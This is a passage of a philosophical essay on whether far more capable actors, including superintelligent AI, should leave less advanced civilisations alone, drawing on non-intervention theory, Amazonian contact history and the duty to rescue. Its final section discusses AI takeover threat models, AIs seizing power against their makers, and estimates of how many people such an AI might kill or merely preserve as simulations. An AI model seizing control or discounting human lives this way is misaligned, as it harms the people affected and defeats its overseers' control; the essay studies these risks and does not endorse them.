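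Scheffler denies that such partiality is an error. People can recognise the value of any number of things, but they can value only some of them in his sense, because valuing a thing involves emotional investment in it and special reasons to act on its behalf. Special concern for people one is close to is part of valuing those relationships and "is not a form of bias". A mother can admit that other children are just as lovable without having any less reason to love her own.

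This seems right about parents, but Scheffler's argument is about what it takes to lead a human life. A mind that had never been attached to anything might lead some other kind of life without making a mistake. The argument therefore supports only the claim that an actor could keep an attachment after reflection, not that every reflective actor would have one.

Frankfurt's lectures suggest why an existing attachment might last. People cannot stop loving simply by deciding to, although some steps might make their love fade. Frankfurt argued that a wholehearted lover cannot bring himself to take those steps, because nothing in him wants to be free of the love. A mind that could edit itself could remove its love for the planet instantly, but it would still love the planet when making that decision, and could foresee what its indifferent successor might do there. In 2024 the philosopher J. Dmitri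 Gallow modelled agents with randomly chosen preferences and found that they had a related but weak tendency to avoid changes to their own desires.

Frankfurt reached his conclusion by stipulating that the lover has no mixed feelings, and he admitted that real people are endlessly ambivalent. An actor might love a planet but also want its star's energy, or be tired of grieving over the planet's wars. Scheffler accepts that attachment exposes people to loss, and that only someone who valued nothing could escape this. Few people can choose to value nothing, but a capable actor could. It could also make a smaller change to itself and move its affection to a copy of the planet that used less energy. A civilisation that survived only because an actor was fond of it would depend on that actor wanting to stay fond of it.

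### Experience machines and virtual worlds

Suppose an actor offered to move a whole people into a computer, with their memories and relationships intact, and then used their planet for something else. Many would feel they had lost something, even if life inside the computer was just as pleasant. Perhaps a physical, mortal civilisation has value that a simulated one lacks.

Philosophers often turn here to the experience machine, which Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Someone floating in a tank, with electrodes attached to their brain, would believe that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. They could choose the next two years of experiences in advance, and once inside would not know that they were in the machine. Nozick's argument is short:

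1. If nothing mattered to people except how their lives feel from the inside, they would have no reason to refuse the machine.
2. They do have reasons to refuse it.
3. Something else therefore matters to them.

He suggested that people want to do certain things, not just feel as if they had done them. They want to be a certain kind of person, but someone in the tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything humans have made.

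Some of the reluctance may be a preference for whatever life one already has. In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard told people that they were already in such a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. When he said nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. When he told them they were really prisoners, 87% chose to stay, and even when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half did. So refusing to enter the machine is weaker evidence for premise 2 than it seems.

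Stanisław Lem imagined a more flexible machine ten years before Nozick, in *Summa Technologiae* (1964). His "phantomatics" would feed a person's brain artificial sensations and adjust them to whatever the person did. Lem worried that someone who had used it could never be sure they had left, because leaving might be part of the vision. A user could make real choices, but the machine would create the friends they met.

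Both machines take a person out of one world and mislead them about another. A simulated civilisation is artificial, as a city is, but it need not mislead anyone. If its inhabitants are conscious, one who shares food during a famine is really being kind to someone who is really hungry. In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that virtual things are real digital objects, made of bits and able to affect one another. People who had always lived in a simulation would be right to believe that their trees and houses exist, although they might be wrong about what these are ultimately made of. Chalmers also objects that Nozick's machine runs a script, whereas people in a virtual world can decide what to do.

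Chalmers's argument succeeds against two of Nozick's three reasons, since simulated people can act and have characters. It is less successful against the third, because a simulation with shortcuts contains only as much nature as its maker put there. Lovett and Riedener hold in *The Good Life as the Life in Touch with the Good* that a life is good for someone to the extent that it is in contact with things good in themselves. On that view, simulated people could have friendship and art as fully as anyone, but might have less contact with the natural world.

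Simulated people would also have bodies of a kind. A simulated farmer could have sore feet, enjoy her bread and die of old age, if her maker had included these things. Many of the goods of bodily life therefore do not require flesh, but they do require consciousness, and Chalmers may be wrong to think that a computer can support it. An actor that was unsure would risk replacing people with detailed simulations that lack consciousness, which is a strong reason to leave people in the bodies they have.

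### Whether bodily life is baggage

An actor without a body might wonder why any of this matters. The "Fun Remainder", a term from a 2026 discussion of what superintelligent minds could value, is whatever would still be missing from a future that was cooperative, free of severe suffering and governed by accurate beliefs. The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who in 2009 listed challenge, novelty, friendship, discovery and sensory experience among the parts of a good life.

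The sceptical view is that values such as play and curiosity are "biological baggage". Play taught young animals useful skills, and curiosity led them to explore places where food was rare. Humans then turned these habits into ideals. Minds that could copy themselves, read one another's thoughts directly and skip childhood might need none of them.

This account of where the ideals came from may be correct, but it does not show that they are worthless. Pain also evolved because it was useful, and that does not make torture harmless. Some of these ideals may also be less specific to humans than they seem. The philosopher Peter Wolfendale argues that a mind can set its own goals only if it can pursue something without first knowing exactly what success would be, as an artist does. If he is right, any independent mind needs something like play. But such a mind could lack all interest in love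 or beauty, and the argument gives no reason to value bodily pleasures such as the taste of a ripe peach.

An actor does not have to share a pleasure to see that it is good for someone else. People don't want to chase sticks, but they can tell that chasing sticks is good for a dog. A bodiless actor could see that food, sport and dancing were good for the inhabitants, and so have a reason not to take these away. This is a reason to treat the inhabitants with care, but the actor could act on it while running the planet's government.

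Mortality is a more doubtful good. The risk of death makes some acts brave, and a limited lifespan forces people to choose how to spend their time. But Frankfurt thought people want to go on living because they love living, not because they have worked out reasons to. A civilisation that withheld a cure for ageing because it found mortal lives more meaningful would impose its own taste on people who mostly want to survive.

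### Bodies without independence

People may picture an untouched civilisation as farmers on a green planet, which runs together having bodies and being independent. Each can exist without the other:

| | Outsiders do not steer it | Outsiders steer it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical bodies | An untouched planet | A planet with an outsider as its governor |
| Simulated bodies | A people that moved into computers it had designed itself | A simulated world whose maker keeps changing it |

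Much of what seems wrong with a simulated life is a lack of independence. Simulated people depend on somebody else's machine, and its owner could pause them, copy them or rewrite their memories. None of this would apply to simulated people who had built and controlled their own computers, but a capable actor could do much the same to biological people.

If physical life has value of its own, that is a reason not to replace a planet's people with a simulation, but not a reason to avoid replacing them with other physical people. An actor able to build a planet-sized computer could presumably grow bodies too. Valuing physical life might even give the actor a reason to intervene on an untouched planet if the inhabitants were about to give up their bodies by choice, though an actor that cared more about their independence would let them do so.

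## Self-determination, and the suffering that restraint would allow

An actor that dislikes a people's plan to give up their bodies, but lets them go ahead, is treating the decision as theirs. It holds back because of what it owes the inhabitants, not because of anything it values or enjoys. Governments in South America face a smaller version of this choice with some Indigenous peoples in the Amazon who live apart from everyone else. The comparison is rough, since these peoples are no less intelligent than their neighbours and the governments are far from all-powerful, but it offers evidence of what can happen when a society with more powerful technology makes contact.

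### Deaths after contact

*Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) covers 117 epidemics that struck 59 Indigenous societies between 1875 and 2008. The epidemics killed more than 11,000 people. A typical one reached a community of 180 and killed 32 people within a year. The average death rate was 25%, and the highest was 97%. Measles, influenza and malaria caused three-quarters of the outbreaks.

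*Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), by the campaign group Survival International, gives a much higher figure, reporting that three-quarters of the peoples who survived contact in the Brazilian Amazon lost more than 80% of their population. The two figures are compatible, because the lower one is for a single epidemic and the higher one is for everything that followed contact, including violence and the loss of land. Six average epidemics in a row, with no births in between, would kill 82% of a population.

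Death rates after first contact have fallen. Walker and colleagues estimated that an epidemic following a contact in 1963 would kill 24% of a community in a year, and that one following a contact in 2015 would kill 10%. They had records of four epidemics after 2000, so the recent figures are uncertain. Hill, who was present soon after several first contacts, concluded that good care can prevent nearly all the deaths if it lasts. In 1978 a band of 25 Ache in Paraguay lost one person after contact. The Yora of Peru also did well while missionaries looked after them, but when the missionaries went on leave after about six months, dozens of Yora died within weeks.

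Brazil's government sought contact with isolated Indigenous peoples for decades. In 1981 Sydney Possuelo, an official at its Indigenous affairs agency, Funai, led an expedition to the Arara people with doctors, nurses, a helicopter and medicines. He was determined that nobody would die, but some of the Arara did. In 1987, according to Survival International, Brazil became the first country to adopt a policy of no contact. Scientific American reported that Possuelo had helped persuade the government that the peoples themselves should decide whether to make contact.

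### The dispute over controlled contact

Walker and Hill challenged such policies in a 2015 editorial in the journal *Science*. Arizona State University's *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes* summarises their argument, which has roughly three steps:

1. Loggers, miners and drug smugglers will sooner or later reach every isolated people.
2. Accidental contact with such intruders is much more dangerous than a visit from a well-prepared medical team.
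3. Governments should therefore make contact first, with doctors and interpreters who are ready to stay for at least a year.

Critics mostly attacked the first step, because governments could keep the intruders out. In *Isolated tribes*, a letter to *Science*, Feather (2015) pointed out that Peru had opened roughly a third of the Yora's protected area to gas extraction. Feather expected oil companies and loggers to exploit any policy of controlled contact to gain access to more land. Griffin reported that 18 experts signed an open letter in which Funai rejected the proposal.

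Survival International counts at least 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries and warns that almost half could disappear within ten years. Daniel Aristizabal, secretary of an international working group on these peoples, told Mongabay (*Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples*, 2025) that he lacked the information to endorse that estimate, but he agreed that the situation was critical.

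The other disagreement is about what isolated peoples want. Hill has found that people who used to live in isolation often say they did so because they feared outsiders would enslave or kill them. According to Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?*, Walker and Hill think that isolated peoples would welcome contact once they knew this was unlikely. That may be true of many of them, but their fear had good grounds. In *Brasil tem 115 registros de povos indígenas isolados* (Oliveira, 2026), the anthropologist Glenn Shepard says that some groups have avoided everyone since the rubber boom around 1900, when rubber barons enslaved and killed Amazonian peoples. If isolated peoples would welcome contact once they felt safe, that is a reason to remove the danger, not to force contact on them.

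In November 2026 about 20 Awá, members of an isolated group in the Brazilian state of Maranhão, came out of the forest near a neighbouring people's village. They apparently asked a government team for yams, which they took back into the forest, according to ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026). *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food* (Rao, 2026) reports that some of them kept appearing over the following days. Funai told Reuters that it had activated a plan to limit the risk of disease and was still not seeking contact (*Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats*, 2026). The government warned that one brief encounter did not mean the Awá had chosen permanent relations.

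### What greater skill would not excuse

A capable actor could avoid nearly all of these deaths. It could speak to a planet by radio from a great distance, and living things that evolved separately might not be able to infect one another. It could also work without breaks. Possuelo's expedition is a warning against overconfidence, but a capable actor could test its methods far more thoroughly than he could. The danger of disease is therefore a reason for a superintelligence to be careful, but only a weak reason for it to stay away.

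Feather's second objection was that outsiders who decide when an isolated people will meet the rest of the world are taking a decision that belongs to that people. This objection applies even if no one dies. The American Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2016) recognises a right to remain in voluntary isolation. In March 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Ecuador had failed to uphold the rights of two such peoples, the Tagaeri and Taromenane.

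The right to self-determination is harder to apply to a whole planet than to an uncontacted people. Uncontacted peoples know that outsiders exist and turn them away, some by laying crossed spears on their paths. A planet's inhabitants who have never heard of the more capable civilisation have not refused contact with it, so any claim they have to be left alone must rest on something else.

### Mill on freedom from outside

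John Stuart Mill offered one such basis in 1859. Mill, in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*, asked whether a free country may help another people to overthrow its own rulers, and answered that it generally should not:

1. Free institutions last only among people who care enough about them to make sacrifices for them.
2. A struggle against their own rulers develops that commitment and shows whether they have it.
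3. If foreigners win the struggle for them, they may never develop it.
4. They will therefore probably lose their freedom again.

Mill allowed some exceptions. If one foreign power is propping up a tyrant, another may step in to restore the balance, and outsiders may impose a settlement on a civil war that neither side can win.

Mill's prediction that free institutions won't last if they depend on foreign intervention has sometimes been wrong. West Germany and Japan kept the democratic institutions they established under Allied occupation after 1945. A superintelligence could presumably do better than the Allies, by intervening at the right time or by guarding the new institutions permanently. Mill could reply that people whose freedom depends on a permanent foreign guard are not really governing themselves, but that is a different argument from his prediction about whether free institutions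 will last.

A bigger problem is that Mill limited the argument to "members of an equal community of nations, like Christian Europe" and excluded peoples he called barbarians. He thought they could not be relied on to follow rules that bound both sides, and that a period of foreign rule would probably benefit them. Mill had worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and in the same essay he defended its 1856 annexation of the Indian kingdom of Oudh, which helped provoke the great rebellion of 1857.

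To a sufficiently capable actor, all of humanity might look like Mill's barbarians, and his essay would then support governing the Earth rather than leaving it alone. Anyone who wants to use his argument for restraint has to drop his exception for barbarians, and there is good reason to. An adult's right to run their own life depends on whether they can understand their situation and make decisions, not on whether someone else is much cleverer. If the same is true of civilisations, most of those with laws and politics would have a right to govern themselves, however far ahead the outsider is.

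### Walzer and Beitz

The political theorist Michael Walzer rebuilt Mill's case without the exception in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), and defended it against critics in *The Moral Standing of States*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a right to shape a common life with their fellow citizens, using traditions they have inherited and still argue about.
2. They can do this only within a political community that outsiders do not control.
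3. Foreigners seldom know enough about another community to say that its government does not suit it.
4. They should therefore presume that it does, and stay out.

The presumption against intervention gives way when a government massacres or enslaves its people, when part of a country is fighting to become independent, or when another foreign power has already intervened.

An actor that has studied a planet for ten thousand years may know enough that step 3 does not apply to it. But Walzer also gave an example that does not depend on ignorance. He imagined that revolutionaries in Algeria had promised a democracy but set up a harsh religious state instead, and that the Swedish government had a chemical it could put in Algeria's water supply. The chemical would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats, and they would not feel that they had lost anything. Walzer thought Sweden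 should not use it.

The family-farm serum in Bostrom's example is similar. It leaves the child free to choose in a sense, but guarantees what the choice will be. In both cases the method works perfectly and everyone is content afterwards. Their contentment doesn't justify the intervention, because the outsider produced it. The better an actor is at making people content with what it has done to them, the weaker their contentment is as evidence that it was right to do it.

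Parents also shape their children's wishes by ordinary means, such as taking them out on the tractor, but those children can still grow up to hate tractors. People can likewise reject a foreign idea they hear, but not one put into their minds through the water supply. These examples give a strong reason not to rewrite people's minds, but a much weaker reason not to send them food.

*Political theory and international relations* (Beitz, 1999; first published in 1979) criticised the idea that states have a right to autonomy as persons do. A state has no life of its own, so its claim to be left alone has to come from the interests of the people who live in it. Beitz concluded that outsiders should respect a state whose institutions are just, or are likely to become just if it is left alone. On this view, a dictator cannot appeal to the autonomy of people he has put in prison. David Luban, another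 of Walzer's critics, wrote that a tyrannical government fits its people "the way the sole of a boot fits a human face".

Beitz accepted that intervening against unjust governments is often unwise, because it is bloody and the interveners have motives of their own. A benevolent and very capable actor would not have these problems. On Beitz's view, such an actor would therefore have little reason to leave an unjust government alone, and many planets might have only unjust governments.

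Self-government probably matters even to people who are not oppressed. In 1905 Norway shared a king and a foreign policy with Sweden but had its own constitution and parliament, and Norwegians were hardly oppressed. They still voted to end the union by 368,208 to 184. People seem to want a part in running their own affairs even when others would run them fairly. But this interest belongs to people who have such a part. Slaves have none, so the argument from self-determination is weakest where people suffer most under their own rulers.

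### The duty to rescue

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that they should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argued that people in rich countries have a similar duty to people dying of hunger abroad. His principle applies even more directly to a capable actor:

1. If someone can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance, they ought to do so.
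2. Famine, slavery and deadly diseases are very bad.
3. A capable actor can end them at almost no cost to itself.
4. It therefore ought to end them, unless doing so would destroy something of comparable importance.

People who resist Singer's conclusion usually say that they would have to give up too much, that somebody else could help, or that aid often fails to reach those who need it. A far more capable civilisation could not give any of these replies. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination ended it in the late 1970s. An unseen observer able to stop it in 1900 would have needed an extremely good reason not to.

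Self-determination does not seem to be a reason for a far more capable civilisation to leave others alone. For most of history, close to half of all children died before they grew up. A two-year-old with smallpox is not exercising a right to shape a common life, and dying removes any chance of doing so later. No society chose to have smallpox, either. If an outsider rescued a planet from every difficulty, its inhabitants might become as dependent as children, but that is a reason to limit help rather than withhold it entirely.

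Intervention is harder to defend when the suffering comes from people's own politics. In 1994, extremists in Rwanda organised the killing of about 800,000 people in roughly a hundred days. The United Nations had some 2,500 peacekeepers there and withdrew most of them. In 2005 its members accepted a responsibility to protect populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Even Walzer, the best-known defender of communal self-determination, would not ask an outsider to stand by, because his exceptions to non-intervention would cover Rwanda.

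Most objections to humanitarian intervention are about what the intervening armies do, such as killing civilians, serving their own governments' interests and leaving chaos behind. An actor that could make every weapon on a planet jam would avoid most of this, so greater skill weakens the case for restraint here too.

However, some rescues, unlike deflecting an asteroid, require the rescuer to stay. A civilisation that frees a planet's slaves has to make sure that they stay free. After the American Civil War, federal troops protected the rights of former slaves in the South. The last of these troops withdrew from that duty in 1877, and over the following decades white-controlled state governments took the vote away from most Black citizens there. A civilisation that abolished slavery on another planet might have to choose between leaving too early, as the Yora's missionaries did, and governing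 for generations. Outside rule might still be better than slavery, but the planet would lose much of its self-government.

### Suffering among wild animals

The suffering of slaves and famine victims may be only a small part of the suffering on an inhabited planet. A female cod can lay millions of eggs, yet if the population is stable, on average only two of a pair's young survive to breed. Most of the others die very early. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that suffering probably outweighs enjoyment among wild animals for this sort of reason. In 2019 Ng and Zach Groff found a mistake in the original model and concluded that it did not show which was greater. It is unclear whether newly hatched fish feel anything. But even if only larger animals can feel, a great many of them starve or die of parasites.

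Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka apply the idea of self-determination to animals in *Zoopolis* (2011). They would allow only limited help to wild animals, whose communities they regard as sovereign because the animals can look after themselves and mostly avoid humans. The philosopher Oscar Horta replied that a human society in which nearly all the children starved would count as a failed state, and few people would cite its sovereignty as a reason not to send food.

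Horta's reply seems right. In Walzer's argument, a community deserves respect because its members work out together how to live, which cod don't do. This does not mean that an actor should start redesigning food chains, since a clumsy attempt could cause more suffering than it prevented. But greater skill can again solve that problem. The United States has already eliminated the screwworm, a parasite whose maggots eat living flesh, within its borders by releasing sterilised flies. It did so to protect cattle, but it also spared deer.

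People on a planet have some claim, though probably not an unlimited one, to decide what happens to the animals around them. On a planet with only animals, nobody's political self-determination is at stake, so the case for leaving it alone would have to rest on the value of variety or untouched nature. It is doubtful whether either could justify so much pain.

### The comparison with the problem of evil

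Theologians have long asked why a good and all-powerful God would permit suffering. A hidden actor that could end suffering but does not is in a somewhat similar position, so it might borrow their answers.

One answer appeals to free will. Bostrom notes that on some theological views, God holds back so that humans can exercise free will. In the 1970s the philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that even God might be unable to create free beings who never do wrong, since God cannot make someone freely choose what is right. Similarly, an actor that prevented every crime would leave a planet's people unable to do serious harm. But a police officer who stops a murder does not take away the murderer's free will, and she preserves the victim's. Free will also gives little reason to allow suffering from diseases such as smallpox.

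John Hick gave another answer in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966). He thought that people can develop courage and compassion only in a world with real dangers, and that God stays partly hidden so that they can come to faith freely. Tsiolkovsky defended the 1914 war with a similar argument. In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), as Michaud describes it, superior beings also conceal themselves for the good of less advanced ones, who can then keep their independence of mind.

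These answers work less well for the actor than for God. Hick recognised that suffering crushes many people instead of improving them, and he relied on a life after death where they could keep developing. The actor has no such afterlife to offer, though it could perhaps record people's brains as they died and revive them elsewhere. That would make death less terrible, but the actor would still have let them suffer first.

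Plantinga also had an easier task, because he wanted to show only that God and evil could exist together, and a merely possible reason is enough for that. An actor deciding whether to end a famine needs a reason that actually holds. Other theologians say that humans should not expect to understand God's reasons. This may comfort a believer who is already sure that God is good, but it doesn't help the actor, which can't act on a reason it hasn't found.

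The actor's inaction is easier to defend than God's in one respect. God, on the usual view, created the world and chose its laws, whereas the actor came across a planet that was already there. The actor has to justify letting a disease continue, but not its existence. An actor that had simulated the planet would have to justify both.

Neither answer accounts well for animal suffering. In 1979 the philosopher William Rowe described a fawn badly burned in a forest fire, which lies in agony for several days before it dies. Nobody sees the fawn, so nobody learns from its suffering. Rowe used the example as evidence against God's existence, and it is at least as good an argument against an actor that could have put out the fire.

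### Limited intervention

Between complete restraint and full control there are several rules that an actor could follow. They lead to quite different results:

| Rule | An asteroid that would kill everyone | A plague that would kill one person in ten | Slavery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction only | Deflect it | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Help on request | Deflect it if asked | Treat those who ask | Free slaves who ask |
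| Offer information | Warn the inhabitants | Explain how to make a vaccine | Help slaves to communicate and organise |
| Protect the right to leave | Evacuate those who want to go | Treat those who come | Take in slaves who want to go |

The first rule has the simplest defence, which is that a civilisation that no longer exists cannot determine anything. Preventing its extinction therefore protects its self-determination as well as its people. But extinction is a strange place to draw the line. On a planet of eight billion, a plague that killed 99.9% of people would leave eight million, probably enough for the species to recover. An actor that followed the rule would therefore let the plague run its course, although it would save the same planet from the asteroid.

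Helping on request would avoid this if the inhabitants knew there was somebody to ask. Telling them would be a very large intervention that the actor could never undo. A request can also be less free than it looks. Survival International argues that when loggers or miners have destroyed a people's hunting grounds, contact is no more voluntary "than contact made at gunpoint", even if the people themselves initiate it. If the Awá asked for yams because intruders had ruined their forest, they needed the government to remove the intruders as well as provide the yams. An actor that had settled all the planets around a civilisation could not treat that civilisation's later plea for resources as a free choice.

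Giving people information is the most respectful kind of help, because they can decide for themselves what to do with it. But the giver cannot easily control how it is used, since the biology needed to make a vaccine can also help people make a weapon. People also cannot decide whether they want to know something without learning roughly what it is. One solution is to begin with warnings about particular dangers, such as an approaching asteroid, because these reveal fairly little else.

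The right to leave protects individuals from their own communities. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues that cultural groups should largely be free to run themselves, provided that members can leave. Susan Moller Okin objected that the people a group treats worst are often the least able to leave. A girl with no schooling may have little choice if leaving means never seeing her family again. A more capable civilisation could give her transport, education and a pleasant place to live, but she would still lose her family.

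Departures also affect those who stay. About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop them. Rulers who could not stop people from leaving would have to treat them better or lose them, so a right to leave could help slaves a good deal without putting an outsider in charge. But the same right could leave a poor, decent society without doctors, and a planet could lose its way of life if most of its young people preferred the more capable civilisation's.

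### Who could consent

Peru faced a small version of this problem in 2015. Michaud recounts that some of the Mashco Piro, an isolated people, came to a riverbank seeking goods from outsiders, while others shot arrows. Nobody could tell whether the people on the riverbank spoke for anyone else. A planet with hundreds of governments would be much more divided, and its slaves and slave owners would give opposite answers about whether outsiders should intervene.

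A vote would not fully solve this, because someone has to decide who votes. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people". If the actor lets the whole planet vote, a large nation may commit a small one to something it hates. If each nation votes separately, the actor accepts borders that may result from conquest.

Whose consent is needed depends partly on the kind of help. A person can accept a vaccine for themselves, and their neighbour's objection carries little weight. Changing the climate affects everyone, so it requires some collective decision. Ending slavery does not require the owners' consent, because they have no right to own people. An actor that waited for everyone to agree would in practice side with whoever benefits from the way things are.

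Individual choices can still add up to a result that nobody chose. For example, each member of a community might sensibly accept a translation device, and their language might disappear within a few generations. The actor could respond by making offers slowly and giving people time to discuss them. But it should not withhold medicine from a sick person to preserve the community's traditions, unless that person agrees.

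In an emergency, a more capable civilisation may have to guess what others want. Doctors treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that almost anyone would want to survive, and the civilisation could deflect an asteroid on the same grounds. It is much less safe to assume that others would want a new constitution or a cure for ageing, and the civilisation could ask them about those first.

### Hidden help

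Helping in secret would avoid the shock of contact. An actor could deflect an asteroid without anyone noticing, and the inhabitants would go on arguing about the same things as before. Such help changes people's circumstances but not their judgement. Walzer's chemical does the opposite. Tough's proposal to disable warheads secretly falls in between, because the generals would still make their own decisions but would be badly wrong about what those decisions could do.

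Secrecy also prevents people from objecting, since they cannot refuse a cure they have never heard of, complain about its side effects or ask why it came so late. One test is whether the actor could reveal what it had done without losing the inhabitants' approval. Most people would probably be grateful to learn that someone had stopped an asteroid, but fewer would be grateful to learn that someone had chosen their presidents, even if those presidents had governed well. The actor has to predict the inhabitants' reaction and might overestimate their approval, but it could reduce that risk by keeping full records and disclosing them later.

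Some philosophers think that even perfect restraint would not make the inhabitants free. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. People whose planet exists only because a capable actor chooses not to touch it are in much the same position, whether or not they know it. To make them free in Pettit's sense, the actor would have to give up its power to interfere at will, or answer to someone able to stop it.

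## Whether powerful actors would choose restraint and keep to it

A capable actor can understand every argument for leaving a planet alone and still not care, just as a smoker can accept the evidence about lung cancer and keep smoking. If there are many such actors, one of them may take over the planet even if all the others hold back.

### Intelligence and goals

In 2012 Bostrom proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal. A better chess program finds better moves, but its goal is still checkmate. In principle, a mind could use superhuman intelligence to count blades of grass. If the thesis is right, a civilisation millions of years ahead of humanity would not necessarily be kinder, although people often assume it would.

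The thesis concerns only which minds are possible, so it does not predict that capable actors will be indifferent to others. It means only that nobody can infer their kindness from their intelligence. But indifference would still be dangerous, since energy and matter are useful for almost any goal, even counting grass. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin disputed part of this in 2025, arguing that not all goals give an agent reason to acquire resources. An inhabited planet would still be at risk, though, if only some actors wanted more energy.

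Other philosophers expect advanced minds to agree about morality. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any sufficiently rational mind can discover certain moral truths.
2. A sufficiently rational mind that discovers a moral truth will act on it.
3. Capable actors are sufficiently rational.
4. They will therefore act on the same moral truths.

Premise 2 is the hardest to defend, because some people seem to know that cruelty is wrong and are cruel anyway. One can reply that these people are not fully rational, but then premise 3 becomes doubtful, since a civilisation might build starships without being fully rational. The conclusion also doesn't imply restraint. If Singer's principle of rescue is among the moral truths, actors that converge on it will intervene to help others, for example by bringing vaccines.

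Bostrom describes some ways civilisations could come to agree even if there are no moral truths. Societies that can redesign themselves and take advice from AI might come to share the same values. Human societies have not converged, but he considers this weak evidence against the idea because their technology is about to change profoundly. He also suggests that AI systems that do not turn out as their makers intended might all end up with similar goals. Civilisations would then agree with one another, but their shared goals might have nothing to do with anyone's welfare.

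### The cheapness argument

Perhaps an actor would need only a little kindness. Suppose it surrounds the Sun with a *Dyson sphere*, a shell of collectors that captures the Sun's light. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius *R* of about 6,370 km, at a distance *d* of about 150 million km. The share of sunlight that reaches it is

π*R*² / 4π*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. The case for expecting an actor to leave a gap in the shell is then simple:

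1. Leaving the Earth its sunlight would take a tiny share of the actor's resources.
2. An actor with even slight concern for the inhabitants would give up that much.
3. Capable actors probably have at least slight concern.

Some enthusiasts for faster AI development leave out the third premise and rely on the size of the solar system alone. Yudkowsky answered them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024). He compared asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, for $77. That is the same share of his wealth as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would not pay unless he wanted to. An actor that leaves a gap for Earth in its shell of solar collectors has slightly less energy for everything else,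 so it needs a motive beyond the loss being small.

Humans might hope to buy their sunlight, since by the law of comparative advantage, even a country that is worse at making everything can trade to both sides' benefit. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 of both, trade cuts Freedonia's work from 26 hours to 25 and Sylvania's from 50 to 45. But the law doesn't show that trading is better than taking the other side's land, which may be worth more than anything its people can sell. Horses lost most of their economic value when cars arrived, and in *But why would the AI kill us?*, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares observes that the remaining horses exist because some people care about them.

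The Arnault comparison drew many objections on the forum LessWrong, where the same essay appeared as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. Readers pointed out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77. One proposed a different comparison, in which Arnault takes over a company that earns $77 a year and builds it up until it earns $170 billion. The founder then asks for a pension of $77 a year to avoid starving. This version is closer to the Earth's position, because the Earth already has its sunlight. But it is persuasive because readers expect Arnault to have some sense of fairness, and a machine or an alien might have none.

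In a 2023 exchange with Soares, Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback, defended the idea that an AI would care slightly about humans. Humans are the only known example of a highly intelligent species, and he estimated that they would devote more than a millionth of their resources to helping weak creatures get what those creatures want. He thought it strange to be confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. Minds have many preferences, so at least one may well be kind, and evolution or training puts little pressure on minds to lose a preference that uses so few resources. He still thought an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

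Soares replied that an AI could care about people in very many ways, few of which would leave people alive and well. In the *Transcript* of a question session on the podcast *Bankless*, Yudkowsky agrees that a tiny amount of care would be enough to spare humanity, but thinks it would be as hard to instil as complete care. He compares it to running Windows 11 on a computer for only a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require somebody to write all of Windows 11. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that acting nicely 95% of the time does not make an AI 95% nice.

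The comparison with Windows is good if people want an AI to give them a wonderful future, since the AI would have to understand a great deal about what they value. The comparison is less convincing if they only want to be left alone. A crude reluctance to destroy living things might be enough for that, and might be much simpler than a full understanding of human welfare.

An actor that cares slightly about others may also fail to act on that concern. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month. An impatient AI might find even that too long, and AIs racing one another might each fear falling behind. An AI might also never get round to keeping humans alive, just as people and organisations rarely get round to their smallest priorities.

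Greenblatt guesses that an AI that had seized power against its makers' intentions would have about an 85% chance of having some small motive to keep people alive, and that such a motive would not be enough about 20% of the time. Together these guesses give roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. He still expects about half of all people to die, partly because the takeover itself could be violent. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. His figures are also about machines made by humans, which would have learned from human writing and spent their training among people. A civilisation from another star would have had no such contact, so there is less reason to expect it to have any particular feeling about humans.

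### Being spared and being left alone

Keeping people alive takes much less energy than leaving them their planet. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 800 billion watts. The Earth receives around 200,000 times as much from the Sun. An actor that wanted only to prevent deaths could take nearly all the sunlight and keep everyone in a shelter. Redwood Research makes a similar distinction, and its estimates suggest how little a slight concern might buy:

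| What the actor preserves | Rough share of its resources | What it could still take away |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of people's minds, running on a computer | About a trillionth, perhaps less | Their bodies, their planet and control of the computer |
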